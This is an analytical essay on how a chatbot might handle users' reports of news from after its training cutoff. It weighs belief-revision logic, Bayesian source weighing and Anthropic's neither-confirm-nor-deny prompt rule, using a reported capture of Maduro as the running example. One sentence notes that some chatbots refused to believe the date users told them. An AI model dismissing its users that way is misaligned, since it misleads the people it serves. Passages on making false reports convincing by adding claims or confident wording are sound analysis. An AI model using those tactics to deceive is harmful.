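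Update can also fail to capture what a report implies about the past. In Lang's example, an agent knows that either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and then sees Bob walk out. Bob must have been inside, so Alice was not there and still isn't. This conclusion doesn't follow under update, because U8 requires carrying forward the world in which Alice was in the office all along. A similar problem arises if the user says that bill A has become law *since* the cutoff. In that case A was not law at the cutoff, so B was, and B probably still is, but update leaves open whether B is law.

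Friedman and Halpern describe a related problem. An agent parks her car with a full tank and goes indoors. When she comes out, she sees the car where she left it, and then notices that the tank is no longer full. She might suspect that her husband borrowed the car. But update depends only on her current beliefs, which now include the belief that the car never moved, and it places unusual events as late as possible. In Friedman and Halpern's model of update, she concludes that the fuel vanished after she came back outside. They prove that update keeps correct beliefs correct when each observation gives enough information about the latest change. This assumption is reasonable for a database whose clerks record every transaction, but less so for a chatbot whose user summarizes fifteen months of events in one sentence.

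Lang explains that update models the effects of an action, not what an agent learns by observing. Updating by φ amounts to sending a robot into the world with the order "make φ true" and hearing nothing back. The agent knows only what the robot will do, so it learns nothing about how things were before. A user's report of Maduro's capture, by contrast, is evidence, and it can bear on what was true last year as well as what is true today.

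The wording of a report often doesn't settle which operation is right. Bonanno imagines an agent who believes the lights in two rooms are either both on or both off. If a camera shows that the light in room B is on, and nobody has entered, the agent should conclude that the light in room A is on too. If the agent instead sees a robot enter room B and trigger the light, it should have no opinion about room A. In both cases the agent learns that the light in room B is on. "A is law now" is ambiguous in the same way, since the user could be describing an old law or a new one.

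### Putting dates on beliefs

Friedman and Halpern reply that revision can handle a changing world if the agent puts dates on its beliefs. Revision requires the truth of each sentence to stay fixed, as it does for a dated sentence like "Maduro held office in September 2024". They show that an agent that updates satisfies nearly all of their conditions for revision once its beliefs are rewritten with dates. The main exception is that the agent may be unable to compare some possibilities, which some versions of revision already allow. Much of the difference between the two theories therefore comes from the language that describes the beliefs.

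With dates, the model's beliefs about Maduro include:

- **h₀**: Maduro held office in September 2024.
- **p**: if he held office in September 2024, he holds office in January 2026.
- **r₁**: if US forces have captured him by January 2026, he does not hold office then.

Together these imply that US forces have not captured him. If the model accepts that they have, it has to give up at least one of the three, and p is by far the weakest because it is only an assumption that things stay as they are. The model keeps h₀, as it would under update, but can still give it up if a different report shows that the past was not as it thought. Dating beliefs also works better than ranking whole beliefs by how fast they perish, because time weakens only the link between the belief about September 2024 and the present, not the belief itself.

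Dated revision can also use a later report to revise beliefs about earlier events. In another of Lang's examples, Alice heads a computer science laboratory and Bob a mathematics laboratory on Monday. On Tuesday the agent hears that one of them has resigned, and on Wednesday that Charles now heads mathematics. Assuming that heads of laboratories usually stay in their jobs, the agent can conclude that Bob resigned and that Alice still heads computer science. With update, the agent would learn that Charles heads mathematics but could not tell whether Alice had kept her job.

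The table compares the three methods on the bills. Dated revision here chooses the history with the fewest changes.

| What the user says | Revision without dates | Update | Revision with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is law now." | B is not law. | B is open. | A was already law, and B is not law. |
| "A has become law since your cutoff." | B is not law. | B is open. | B was law at the cutoff and still is. |

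Dated revision is clearly best in the second row. In the first row, the best method depends on how much time has passed since the cutoff. Suppose exactly one of the bills was law at the cutoff, with each equally likely, that legislators repeal neither, and that the other bill has passed since with probability s. Then A is law today with probability (1+s)/2, and both bills are law with probability s. Given that A is law, the chance that B is law too is 2s/(1+s). If s is 2 percent, as it might be a few weeks after the cutoff, that chance is 4 percent and revision is nearly right. If s is 30 percent, the chance is 46 percent, and it is better to leave the question open, as update does. Choosing the history with the fewest changes ignores how likely it is that the other bill has passed since the cutoff.

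Boutilier reached a similar view in *Generalized Update* (1995). He argued that revision and update are each too restrictive because ordinary belief change involves elements of both, and he built a model in which news of a change can also correct earlier beliefs. Plain revision and plain update are special cases of this model. Together, this work makes a good case for attaching dates to beliefs rather than relying on either revision or update alone. But Friedman and Halpern's result assumes that the agent always knows what time it is and remembers everything it has observed, and a chatbot may do neither.

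### How fast beliefs about the present should weaken

To treat a report as news, a model needs to know where its knowledge ends as well as today's date.

Neither revision nor update weakens a belief just because time has passed. In Friedman and Halpern's example, the agent is indoors and observes nothing, so under U2 she keeps her beliefs about the car, even if she stays inside for ten years. A model that followed this rule would be as sure who Venezuela's president is two years after its cutoff as it was at the cutoff, until somebody told it otherwise.

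A simple alternative is to multiply the model's confidence at the cutoff by the chance that the fact has survived:

S(t) = exp(−t/T)

Here t is the number of months since the cutoff, and T is the average number of months that such a fact will remain true. With the earlier made-up average of five more years for an officeholder, T is 60. For comparison, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve left its target interest rate unchanged in 78 percent of months between 1999 and 2026. If each month were independent of the last, the chance of no change over t months would be 0.78 to the power t.

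| Time since the cutoff | Same officeholder | No change in the Federal Reserve's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 95% | 47% |
| 12 months | 82% | 5% |
| 24 months | 67% | under 1% |

Both columns are crude. The Federal Reserve tends to change rates in runs and then hold them for long stretches, so a rate in a quiet period will often last longer than the estimate. Officeholders mostly leave at elections, so a president with three years left in a fixed term is more likely to stay in office than the formula suggests, and one who faces voters next month is much less likely to. A model that knows the electoral calendar should adjust its estimate accordingly.

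The formula is still useful for deciding how to answer before a user reports any change. Three months after the cutoff, a model can reasonably name the officeholder and mention the date of its information. After two years, there is a one-in-three chance that the name is wrong, and the model should say so or search. A model that doesn't know the current date can average over the period when it is likely to be in use. If the date is equally likely to fall anywhere from 6 to 30 months after the cutoff, an officeholder has a 75 percent chance of still being in place. Some chatbots have refused to believe the date even when users told them.

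The survival rate covers every way of leaving office, so the chance that a foreign army has seized the president needs its own, much lower estimate. That estimate also depends on how much time has passed.

### Whether models know where their knowledge ends

The date is easy to supply. It is harder to say where a model's knowledge ends, and models themselves are unreliable guides.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured this with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week. They chose events that a model could not easily have predicted, and told the models to write "I don't know" if they did not know. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. An algorithm then looked for dates when a model's average score dropped suddenly.

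Many models had more than one such date. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. The last drop is close to Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025, but the model's knowledge was already less complete for the nearly two years before that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs reflect different stages of training.

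There is some reason to doubt that explanation. In their results, eleven models from nine developers have a drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder then, or the developers may have relied on the same collection of web pages. Grok 3 and GPT-4o don't have this drop, so harder questions may not be the whole explanation. The later drops vary much more between models and are better evidence of real cutoffs.

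After their last drop, models declined to answer anywhere from 13 percent of questions (Gemma 3 4B) to 99 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Gemma mostly guessed, although the prompt gave it the option to decline. But a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model can identify its own cutoff, since Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 29 percent of questions from the period where it performed best.

Asking a model for its cutoff does not work well either. Most of the models gave a date earlier than their last measured drop in score. Grok 4's answer was more than a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although its score dropped in September 2023. One plausible reason is that people keep writing about events for years, so the training data contains less about the last months before a cutoff. This error makes a model treat its beliefs as more out of date than they are. If it assumes 24 months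 have passed when only 12 have, the formula gives an officeholder a 67 percent chance of still being in place instead of 82 percent.

The opposite error is more dangerous. A model that wrongly believes it knows everything important about 2022 will treat having no record of a 2022 event as evidence that the user is mistaken. Qian and colleagues tested for this by asking models about 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, the share prices of 50 companies and Federal Reserve decisions. One question asked only for the value, and another offered each possible value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. To measure knowledge, they excluded figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and they weighted the Federal Reserve's decisions so that always answering "unchanged" gave no advantage. Chance accuracy was about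 27 percent.

They put the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its own level for 2015 to 2020. Its claims ended at the last quarter in which it claimed to know at least half as often as in those years. The results for four large models were:

| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Developer's stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
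| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to around chance seven quarters before it stopped claiming knowledge and ten quarters before its developer's stated cutoff. A looser threshold barely changed the seven-quarter gap but widened GPT-4o's from one quarter to six, so the smaller gaps are less certain.

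Pęzik and colleagues put the last drop for the same Llama model in September 2023, more than two years later than Qian and colleagues did. Both could be right, since one group asked about widely reported news and the other about monthly figures and share prices. If so, a model's knowledge has no single end date. A model may be able to answer who won an election in 2023 but not what the inflation rate was that month, and it would need to measure elapsed time differently for each.

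GPT-5's boundary was better placed, but its reports greatly understated its knowledge. It answered 76 percent of the controlled facts correctly and reported knowing only 38 percent of the full set. Within the period its knowledge covered, it was right about 75 percent of the facts it reported not knowing. So when GPT-5 reports no knowledge of an event, that is weak evidence that the event came after its cutoff. None of these models is among the newest, and later ones may estimate their own knowledge more accurately.

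The study also shows that a date in the context can change how often a model claims to know an outcome, with little effect on its accuracy. GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome in 39 percent of its answers. When Qian and colleagues told it to assume that it was answering on a particular past date, that share fell to 1 percent, while its accuracy went from 76 to 75 percent. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 37 to 46 percent. The test used pretend dates in the past, so it doesn't establish that a true, later date makes a model less confident about the present by the right amount. Developers can still state both the date and the cutoff in the system prompt so that the model doesn't have to guess them, as Anthropic does for Opus 5 in its apps.

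## Judging the source before accepting the report

Revision and update both follow the Success postulate, which requires the agent to believe whatever the user reports. Since the 1990s, logicians have developed theories that drop this postulate, so the agent can refuse a report or accept only part of it. These theories differ in their criteria for accepting a claim.

### Refusing a report outright

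David Makinson's screened revision (1997) adds a test before AGM revision. The agent has a set of core beliefs that are immune to revision. If a report is consistent with the core beliefs the agent currently holds, the agent revises its belief set K. Otherwise, K stays the same. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, the revision must also protect the core beliefs. A weaker rule called relative success replaces AGM's Success postulate. It requires that, after a report, the agent either believes the claim or has the same beliefs as before.

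Suppose the model's core contains r (if US forces have captured Maduro, he does not hold office), along with well-documented past dates and the laws of nature. The report c is consistent with all of these, so the model accepts it. Because the model must keep r, it gives up h (Maduro holds office) and doesn't conclude that he governs from jail. If the core also contained h, the model would deny the capture, so a sensible core leaves out anything that can become outdated. But a model with that core would also have accepted the report on 3 January 2025, when it was false. The core only blocks reports of impossible things, so it would let through most false news, which describes things that could have happened.

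Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, generalized the idea. Their agent has a set C of credible claims, and

K∘φ = K∗φ if φ is in C, and K∘φ = K otherwise

Relative success again replaces Success. The definition puts almost no limits on C, so Hansson and colleagues discuss conditions on it. One is that if a claim is credible, so is everything that follows from it. Another is that if "φ or ψ" is credible, at least one of φ and ψ is credible. They prove that when C meets both conditions and contains no contradictions, some set of core beliefs gives the same results. Vacuity holds only if C includes every claim that K does not contradict.

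If an agent can refuse reports, Subexpansion, the AGM postulate about compound reports, could make it accept any incredible claim that is combined with a harmless one. Suppose the model refuses c and has no opinion about whether Venezuela's oil minister has resigned. A user then reports both. Refusing c leaves K unchanged, and K is consistent with the resignation, so Subexpansion requires the model to believe the resignation after hearing the combined report. Its beliefs have then changed, so by relative success it must believe the whole report, including the capture. Hansson and colleagues therefore apply Subexpansion only when the agent accepts the first claim.

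In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), an agent does not entertain claims that are too remote from its current beliefs. Those beliefs can include today's date, so a model could reject "US forces have captured Maduro" as not credible the day after its training cutoff but treat it as credible fifteen months later. However, the test applies only to the sentence, so it gives the same result whether the report comes from a news agency or an anonymous user.

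A claim can also be only somewhat credible. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) describes an agent that responds to such a claim by giving up its negation without accepting the claim itself. If c is at this lower level of credibility, the model stops believing not-c. With the sensible ordering of situations, it keeps r and has no opinion about whether Maduro is in office or in custody.

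### Accepting part of a report

Users often mix true news with exaggeration. Fermé and Hansson (1999), in *Selective revision*, let the agent accept only part of what it hears:

K∘φ = K∗f(φ)

The function f picks out the credible part of the report. Garapa (2022) repeats Fermé and Hansson's example of a father whose young daughter tells him that a dinosaur broke her grandmother's vase. He believes that the vase is broken but rejects the claim that a dinosaur broke it. Proxy success replaces Success. It requires the agent to accept some claim that follows from the report and to end up with the same beliefs as if it had heard only that claim. Fermé and Hansson keep Vacuity by having f return the whole report whenever K does not contradict it.

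If a user writes that US forces captured Maduro and that he escaped the same afternoon by turning invisible, a model using selective revision can accept only the capture. The theory of selective revision doesn't explain how to find the credible part of a report. A natural way is to ask which parts the source would know about, and Richard Booth and Aaron Hunter built a theory on that idea.

*Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that she has a throat infection and that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. The patient should believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel. The paper models this by having the agent sort all possible situations into groups for each source, with two situations in the same group if the agent doesn't trust the source to tell them apart. When the source reports φ, the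 agent widens the report to cover every group that contains a situation where φ is true, then revises its beliefs by the widened report using ordinary AGM revision.

Suppose the user is a clerk in a Caracas ministry who sees who signs the decrees but has no idea where Maduro is. The model trusts the clerk only to tell whether Maduro is in office. If the clerk writes that US forces have captured Maduro and that he no longer governs, the model accepts only that he no longer governs. The closest situation in the sensible ordering where this is true is "out of office, not captured", so the model believes that Maduro has lost power but still denies the capture. This is a reasonable use of the clerk's evidence, even though the model is wrong about the capture.

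Booth and Hunter replace Success with proxy success. They also give up Vacuity, because they see no reason to believe an untrusted source merely because its claim doesn't contradict what the agent already believes. This matters for chatbots, which have no information about most people. If a user reports that a neighbor has been convicted of fraud, K probably doesn't contradict it, and an agent that obeys Vacuity has to believe it.

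This kind of trust can be manipulated. In another of their examples, a lamp shines brightly with two good batteries, dimly with one and not at all with none. You supplied one battery, which you believe works, and an adversary supplied the other. The adversary tests the lamp in private and tells you that their battery works. You trust them only to know how many batteries work, so you don't accept the claim, because they may have seen a dim light and assumed that your battery was the dead one. But if they report that *both* batteries work, you believe them, and so you believe that theirs works. Someone who wants a chatbot to accept a false report could likewise make it more convincing by adding further claims.

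The theory's main weakness here is that its groups represent expertise, while doubts about users mostly concern jokes, tests and hoaxes. Anyone who reads the news can tell whether US forces have captured a president, so by this measure the model should trust nearly every user completely, and its revision becomes ordinary AGM revision. The theory also requires an agent that trusts a source about φ to trust it equally about not-φ. That is wrong for pranksters, since hardly anyone would bother to invent the news that Maduro is still in office.

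Groups also give no way to choose between two trusted sources that disagree. Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, had already proposed using distances for this. The larger the distance between two situations, the more the agent trusts the source to tell them apart. Probability is a more familiar measure of degrees of trust, and it can account for dishonesty.

### How probable the report makes the event

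Let u now be the fact that the user has asked, "Who is running Venezuela now that the Americans have Maduro?" Bayes's theorem gives the odds that the capture happened:

P(c | u) / P(not-c | u) = [P(c) / P(not-c)] × [P(u | c) / P(u | not-c)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after reading the message. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds before reading it. The second is the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the message is if the capture happened than if it did not.

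The following numbers are made up. Suppose the model assigns a 1 percent probability to US forces having captured Maduro in the year or so since its cutoff, which gives prior odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a question taking the capture for granted appears in one conversation in a thousand if it happened, and in one in a million if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000 and the posterior odds are 1,000 to 99, so a single question from a stranger raises the probability of a capture from 1 percent to about 91 percent.

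If a hoax about Maduro's capture is spreading, many sincere people will ask the same question. Suppose the hoax makes the question twenty times as common when the capture hasn't happened. The likelihood ratio then falls to 50, and the probability of a capture falls to about 34 percent, even though the user is just as honest.

Now suppose there is no hoax, but the model wrongly thinks no time has passed. Its prior might be 0.01 percent, the chance of a capture within about four days at a rate of 1 percent per year. The same question then raises the probability to only about 9 percent.

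| Situation | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows a year has passed | 1% | 1,000 | 91% |
| A hoax is circulating | 1% | 50 | 34% |
| The model thinks no time has passed | 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| Hoax and wrong date together | 0.01% | 50 | 0.5% |

A model may judge the user correctly and still deny that Maduro has left Caracas, only because it has the wrong date. At these rates, the probability passes 50 percent when the model believes that a little over five weeks have passed since its cutoff. Giving the model the date is therefore at least as important as teaching it to judge people.

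The likelihood ratio is the hardest number to estimate. It depends on who uses the product and why. On a service where researchers test models with invented news, it may be close to 1, and a question about Maduro's capture is then almost no evidence that it happened. Among people asking for help with a newsletter on Latin America, it could be far above 1,000. A developer could estimate it by checking how often users' reports of each kind of post-cutoff event turn out to be true.

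This calculation cannot be combined with credibility-limited revision by letting C contain every claim whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50 percent, because that would break one of the conditions on C. Suppose a president could have left office in four ways, each with a 20 percent chance. "He left in one of these four ways" is 80 percent likely and therefore credible, but none of the four is credible by itself. Hansson and colleagues' condition on "or" rules this out, so no set of core beliefs can reproduce a probability threshold here. For news, the threshold gives the better answer, because a model can have good reason to believe that a president has left office without knowing how.

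### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the model is 91 percent confident that a capture happened, then searches the web and finds no mention of it. How much its confidence should fall depends on how likely the search was to miss a real capture. For simplicity, assume that the search always finds nothing if there was no capture, and that the user's question and the search result are independent pieces of evidence.

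| Chance of an empty search if the capture happened | Probability of a capture after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 100% | 91% |

The top row fits a working search engine several weeks after the reported raid, when thousands of pages would mention it if it had happened. An empty result is strong evidence that the user is wrong, and the model should stop believing the report. The 50 percent row is closer to the first hour, when few outlets have published and the search index may not include their stories yet. The bottom row describes a tool that is broken or searches only a company's own documents, so an empty result is not evidence either way.

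A model has to know which row applies, and an empty list of results doesn't show that. It should also consider how well known the event would be, because an empty search is strong evidence against a report that a president was captured but very weak evidence against a report that a local library changed managers. Pages that call Maduro president but predate his reported capture are barely stronger evidence than an empty search. A page from the day after the reported raid that describes him chairing a cabinet meeting in Caracas would be much stronger evidence against the report.

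### Miracles and lottery numbers

In "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume argued that we should believe a report of a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the report to be false than for the event to have happened. His test resembles the calculation above. With the first set of numbers, the chance that US forces captured Maduro and a given conversation includes the question is 1 percent of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000. The chance that they didn't and the conversation includes it anyway is about one in a million. The true report is ten times as likely as the false one, so it passes. Hume thought that reports of miracles would not pass, because all our experience supports the laws of nature, while lies and credulity are common.

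Richard Price, who published Bayes's theorem after Bayes's death, replied in 1767 that improbability alone can't be a reason to reject testimony. People believe a newspaper that prints the winning number of a lottery, although that number was extremely unlikely to win. The reply works because a specific falsehood is also improbable. A newspaper that prints the wrong number could have printed any other wrong number.

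Pierre-Simon Laplace later gave two examples that show how far this reply extends. In the first, someone draws one of 1,000 numbers from an urn, and a witness who is right nine times out of ten announces number 79. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong numbers, the chance of hearing "79" when another number was drawn is 0.1/999. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1/999, or 8,991. The prior odds were 1 to 999, so the posterior odds that the witness is right are 9 to 1, the same as for any other number the witness might announce.

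If the urn instead holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and the same witness reports that the white ball was drawn, the prior odds are again 1 to 999. But a witness who misreports a black ball can only say it was white, so the likelihood ratio is 9 and the probability that the ball was white is under 1 percent. The draw is as improbable as number 79 and the witness is as reliable, but every mistake about a black ball produces the same false report, while mistakes about a numbered ball are spread across many wrong numbers.

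Much news is like the lottery. If a user says that a match ended 4–3, that inflation was 2.7 percent in March or that an unfamiliar person is the new agriculture minister, the exact claim is improbable, but so is the chance that a mistaken user would have come up with it. A model should not reject such a report because it would never have predicted it. (The argument fails if there is an obvious wrong answer, such as last month's figure, that many mistaken users would give.)

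Hoaxes are more like the white ball case. People who invent news choose celebrity deaths, assassinations, coups and resignations, rather than choosing at random from everything that hasn't happened, and they repeat one another's inventions. A popular false story therefore produces many false reports of the same event, which the lottery reply assumes are rare, so Hume's caution is appropriate.

Maduro's capture is somewhere in between. A user inventing news about Venezuela could have chosen a coup, an election defeat or a flight to Havana, but an American raid is also one of the first things a prankster would think of. Unlike Hume's miracles, a president's fall is more likely to have happened the more months have passed since the training cutoff.

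The lottery reply also applies to added detail. A user who says that the raid took place before dawn on 3 January makes a more specific and therefore less probable claim, but a user inventing the story would have been unlikely to choose that date and hour. If the model can't check the details, these two effects roughly cancel, and the details shouldn't change how willing it is to believe in the raid. Details help when the model can check them, for example when the user correctly names a little-known vice president who would take over.

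### Whether models weigh their sources

Recent experiments suggest that language models hardly take the source into account unless something makes them do so. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named news outlet had given a certain figure, asked "What do you think now?" and measured how far the answer moved. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The study included nearly 670,000 trials and 132 outlets, which varied in popularity and in how reliable professional raters considered them.

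When two outlets reported on the same question, the models revised their answers more for the more reliable outlet 51 to 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The size of the revision had an overall correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Both correlations are tiny, but they suggest that an outlet's popularity influences the models slightly more than its accuracy. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at telling good outlets from bad ones.

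Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether the models' behavior could be explained by their having only a user's word for what an outlet had said. In tests on two smaller models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, they presented the claim as one that the model had searched for and verified, or as a retrieved snippet. Neither version made a detectable difference. This is bad news for retrieval, because giving a model a page does not ensure that it judges who wrote it.

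The models do have some information about outlets. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each outlet before answering, their ratings correlated with professional ones at 0.41. The size of the changes in their answers then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but still only at 0.09 with the professional ones. Much of the problem is therefore that models don't use the information they have unless a prompt brings it up. Telling them to combine old and new evidence in a Bayesian way also made them more sensitive to sources, but it made them change their answers too much and abandon correct ones more often.

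These questions were about fixed facts from the past, which a model may have seen in training, so they don't directly test how it handles news from after the cutoff. If anything, the source should matter more for such news, because a model is less able to use its stored knowledge to tell that a claim is wrong. Current models may do better than GPT-5, the newest model tested, but among the tested models, larger and newer ones did no better.

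Models take a source's reliability into account much more readily when the context contains evidence of it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) showed six models a log of weekly predictions by two forecasters in an invented river village. One forecaster had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Every model then gave new river forecasts more credence when they came from the better forecaster, by 16 to 41 points on a 100-point scale.

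Guan then had the forecasters explain events in the village, such as a summer fever. When the proposed cause was natural, such as goat pens on the riverbank, the better record added 18 to 30 points in five of the six models. When the cause was spirits from the burial ground, it added at most 6 points. Part of this difference could be a floor effect, since the models gave spirits almost no credence to begin with. To check, Guan asked the models to answer as villagers in a place where spirits exist. The gap persisted in four of those five models and disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B. The sixth model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave the record almost no weight outside river forecasts.

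This resembles Booth and Hunter's domain-specific trust, although the models' boundaries are not always sensible. Guan also varied how the better forecaster claimed to make predictions. When the forecaster said the predictions came from a river spirit instead of a measuring post, all six models trusted the forecaster less about natural causes, even though the log was identical.

A chatbot can treat a user's earlier statements as a track record. If the model can confirm several of them, the user's next claim deserves more trust, at least on similar subjects. Most conversations are too short for this. If a user opens by asking who runs Venezuela, the model is unlikely to have many earlier statements to check.

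Software can also calculate reliability explicitly. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied a memory system that stores probabilities instead of plain facts. For each attribute of a person or thing, such as someone's employer, it keeps a probability for every possible value and applies Bayes's theorem when a new statement arrives. Singh compared this with simply keeping the latest statement:

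| Test | Bayesian memory | Keep the latest statement |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated statements, all given the same reliability | 67.1 | 73.5 |
| Simulated statements with their true reliability | 100 | 74.3 |
| Written statements, with reliability estimated from wording | 100 | 67 |

Bayes's theorem adds little without good likelihoods. The Bayesian calculation did slightly worse than the crude rule when it had no information about reliability, but the system made no errors once it had that information. In the last test, the system also beat a language model that read all the statements in order and scored 90.

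The perfect scores come from artificial tests in which confidently worded statements were usually true. In one set of scenarios, Singh made the false statements sound confident and the true ones hesitant. The system scored 0 on these, while keeping the latest statement scored 42. Liars can easily sound confident, and when Singh phrased false statements in an authoritative style, the system gave them an average reliability of 0.96.

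The formula also relies on the assumption behind the lottery reply, that a mistaken source is equally likely to name any wrong answer. It gives the reported value a likelihood equal to the source's reliability and divides the remainder evenly among the other values. A coordinated hoax violates this assumption, and the more possible values there are, the more the formula overstates the probability that the hoax is true.

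Singh proposes basing trust on the channel through which a statement arrives. Hesitant wording can lower a statement's reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above a cap set for the channel. In a simulation, 50 false statements from an untrusted channel failed to overturn a belief that rested on four trusted statements, but they overturned it under every alternative method. The method depends on someone assigning the caps correctly, and it fails if a false statement arrives through a trusted tool.

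The cap can also block true news. When Singh sent true corrections through a low-trust channel, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent. The same problem arises when a user tells a model without search that US forces have captured Maduro. The report is true, but it comes through the channel a cautious developer would trust least, and it contradicts a stale belief learned from thousands of respectable newspapers. A cap low enough to stop every hoax would also make the model keep denying the capture.

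## Withholding judgement until the report is checked

One unverified message will often leave a model unsure whether an event happened, however carefully it weighs its sources. It can then decline to say either way until somebody has checked. Anthropic tells Claude to do this in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, which puts the model's reliable cutoff at the end of June. Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't verify without search. If somebody asks who holds an office, it should give the latest name it knows, add that the name may be out of date, and suggest a web search.

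### How the rule developed

Anthropic's published prompts go back to July 2024, and the instructions about later news have changed several times.

| Prompt | What Claude should do about news from after its cutoff |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5, July 2024 | Answer as a well-informed person from April 2024 would (no separate rule for later news) |
| Sonnet 3.5, September 2024 | State its cutoff, and never call the news unverified or a rumor |
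| Sonnet 3.5, October 2024 | Discuss the event as the user presents it, without confirming or denying it |
| Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | Tell the user that it can't know either way |
| Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Neither agree with the claim nor deny it |
| Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Avoid agreeing or denying, because it can't verify the claim with search off |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny claims that it can't verify without search |

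The September 2024 rule guarded only against denial, since calling a true story a rumor is almost the same as denying it. Six weeks later, and two weeks before the US presidential election, Anthropic also told Claude not to confirm such stories or speculate about current events, especially elections in progress.

Anthropic seems to intend the rule for models that cannot check. In autumn 2025, it told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for news without asking permission, taking particular care over deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents. That same autumn, it told Haiku 4.5 to neither agree nor deny, and to suggest that the user turn search on. For current models, Anthropic publishes only a version that covers some chats with search off. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that Fable 5.1 described separate, unpublished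 instructions for search. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one fits what Anthropic says.

The May 2025 prompt also included a notice about the 2024 US election, although Donald Trump's victory and inauguration both came before the model's reliable cutoff at the end of January 2025. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 no longer included the notice. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, attributes the removal to that model's later cutoff of January 2026.

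The neither-confirm-nor-deny rule has lasted longer. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic added guidance on questions about politicians and voting to the prompt for Claude Opus 5 but left the rule unchanged.

By contrast, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rank answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. They also advise models to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does.

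Whether silence beats a hedged answer then depends on how likely the hedged answer is to be right. Suppose a hedged right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a hedged wrong answer costs k. If the answer has probability p of being right, hedging is better than silence when

p > k/(1+k)

The threshold is 50 percent if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and 80 percent if a wrong answer does four times as much harm. In the earlier made-up example, a stranger's question raised the probability of Maduro's capture to 91 percent, or to 34 percent when a hoax was circulating. At either threshold, the model should say that the capture has probably happened in the first case and say nothing about it in the second. Under Anthropic's rule, the model gives the same reply in both cases.

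### Suspending belief as contraction

Anthropic's rule covers what Claude says. To follow it sincerely, a model also has to change what it believes, because it starts out believing not-c. (Recall that c is the claim that US forces have captured Maduro, h is the claim that he holds office, and r is "if c, then not h".) Withholding judgement means having neither c nor not-c in the belief set K. The model gets there by contraction:

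K÷¬c

This is the first step of the Levi identity. The model removes not-c and stops there, so c stays out too.

As in revision, the model can't keep both h and r. With the sensible ordering of situations, the model adds the closest situation in which US forces have captured Maduro to the one it already believed in. Now either he is in office and free, or he is in custody and out of office. The model keeps the rule r because it holds in both situations, but has to give up h, its belief that Maduro holds office now, because h holds in only one.

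The table adds h₀, the dated belief that he held office in September 2024.

| Claim | Before the report | While withholding | If a search confirms c | If a search refutes c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c: US forces have captured him | rejected | open | believed | rejected |
| h: he holds office now | believed | open | rejected | believed |
| r: if c, then not h | believed | believed | believed | believed |
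| h₀: he held office in September 2024 | believed | believed | believed | believed |

From the second column, the model can reach either of the last two by simply adding the result of the search. Adding c completes the Levi identity and gives K∗c. Adding not-c brings back all of K, by an AGM postulate for contraction called Recovery:

K ⊆ (K÷φ)+φ

Recovery is controversial in general, but it suits a debunked hoax, which shouldn't leave a model with fewer beliefs than it had before. However, Recovery restores h at full strength, and Maduro could have left office some other way in the intervening fifteen months, so the model still has to discount h for its age.

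A model that declines to comment on the capture and then drafts a letter to "President Nicolás Maduro" has not withheld judgement, because it is still relying on h. It implicitly denies the user's report by addressing Maduro as president.

The same constraint holds for probabilities. Since Maduro cannot be both in custody and governing,

P(h) ≤ 1 − P(c)

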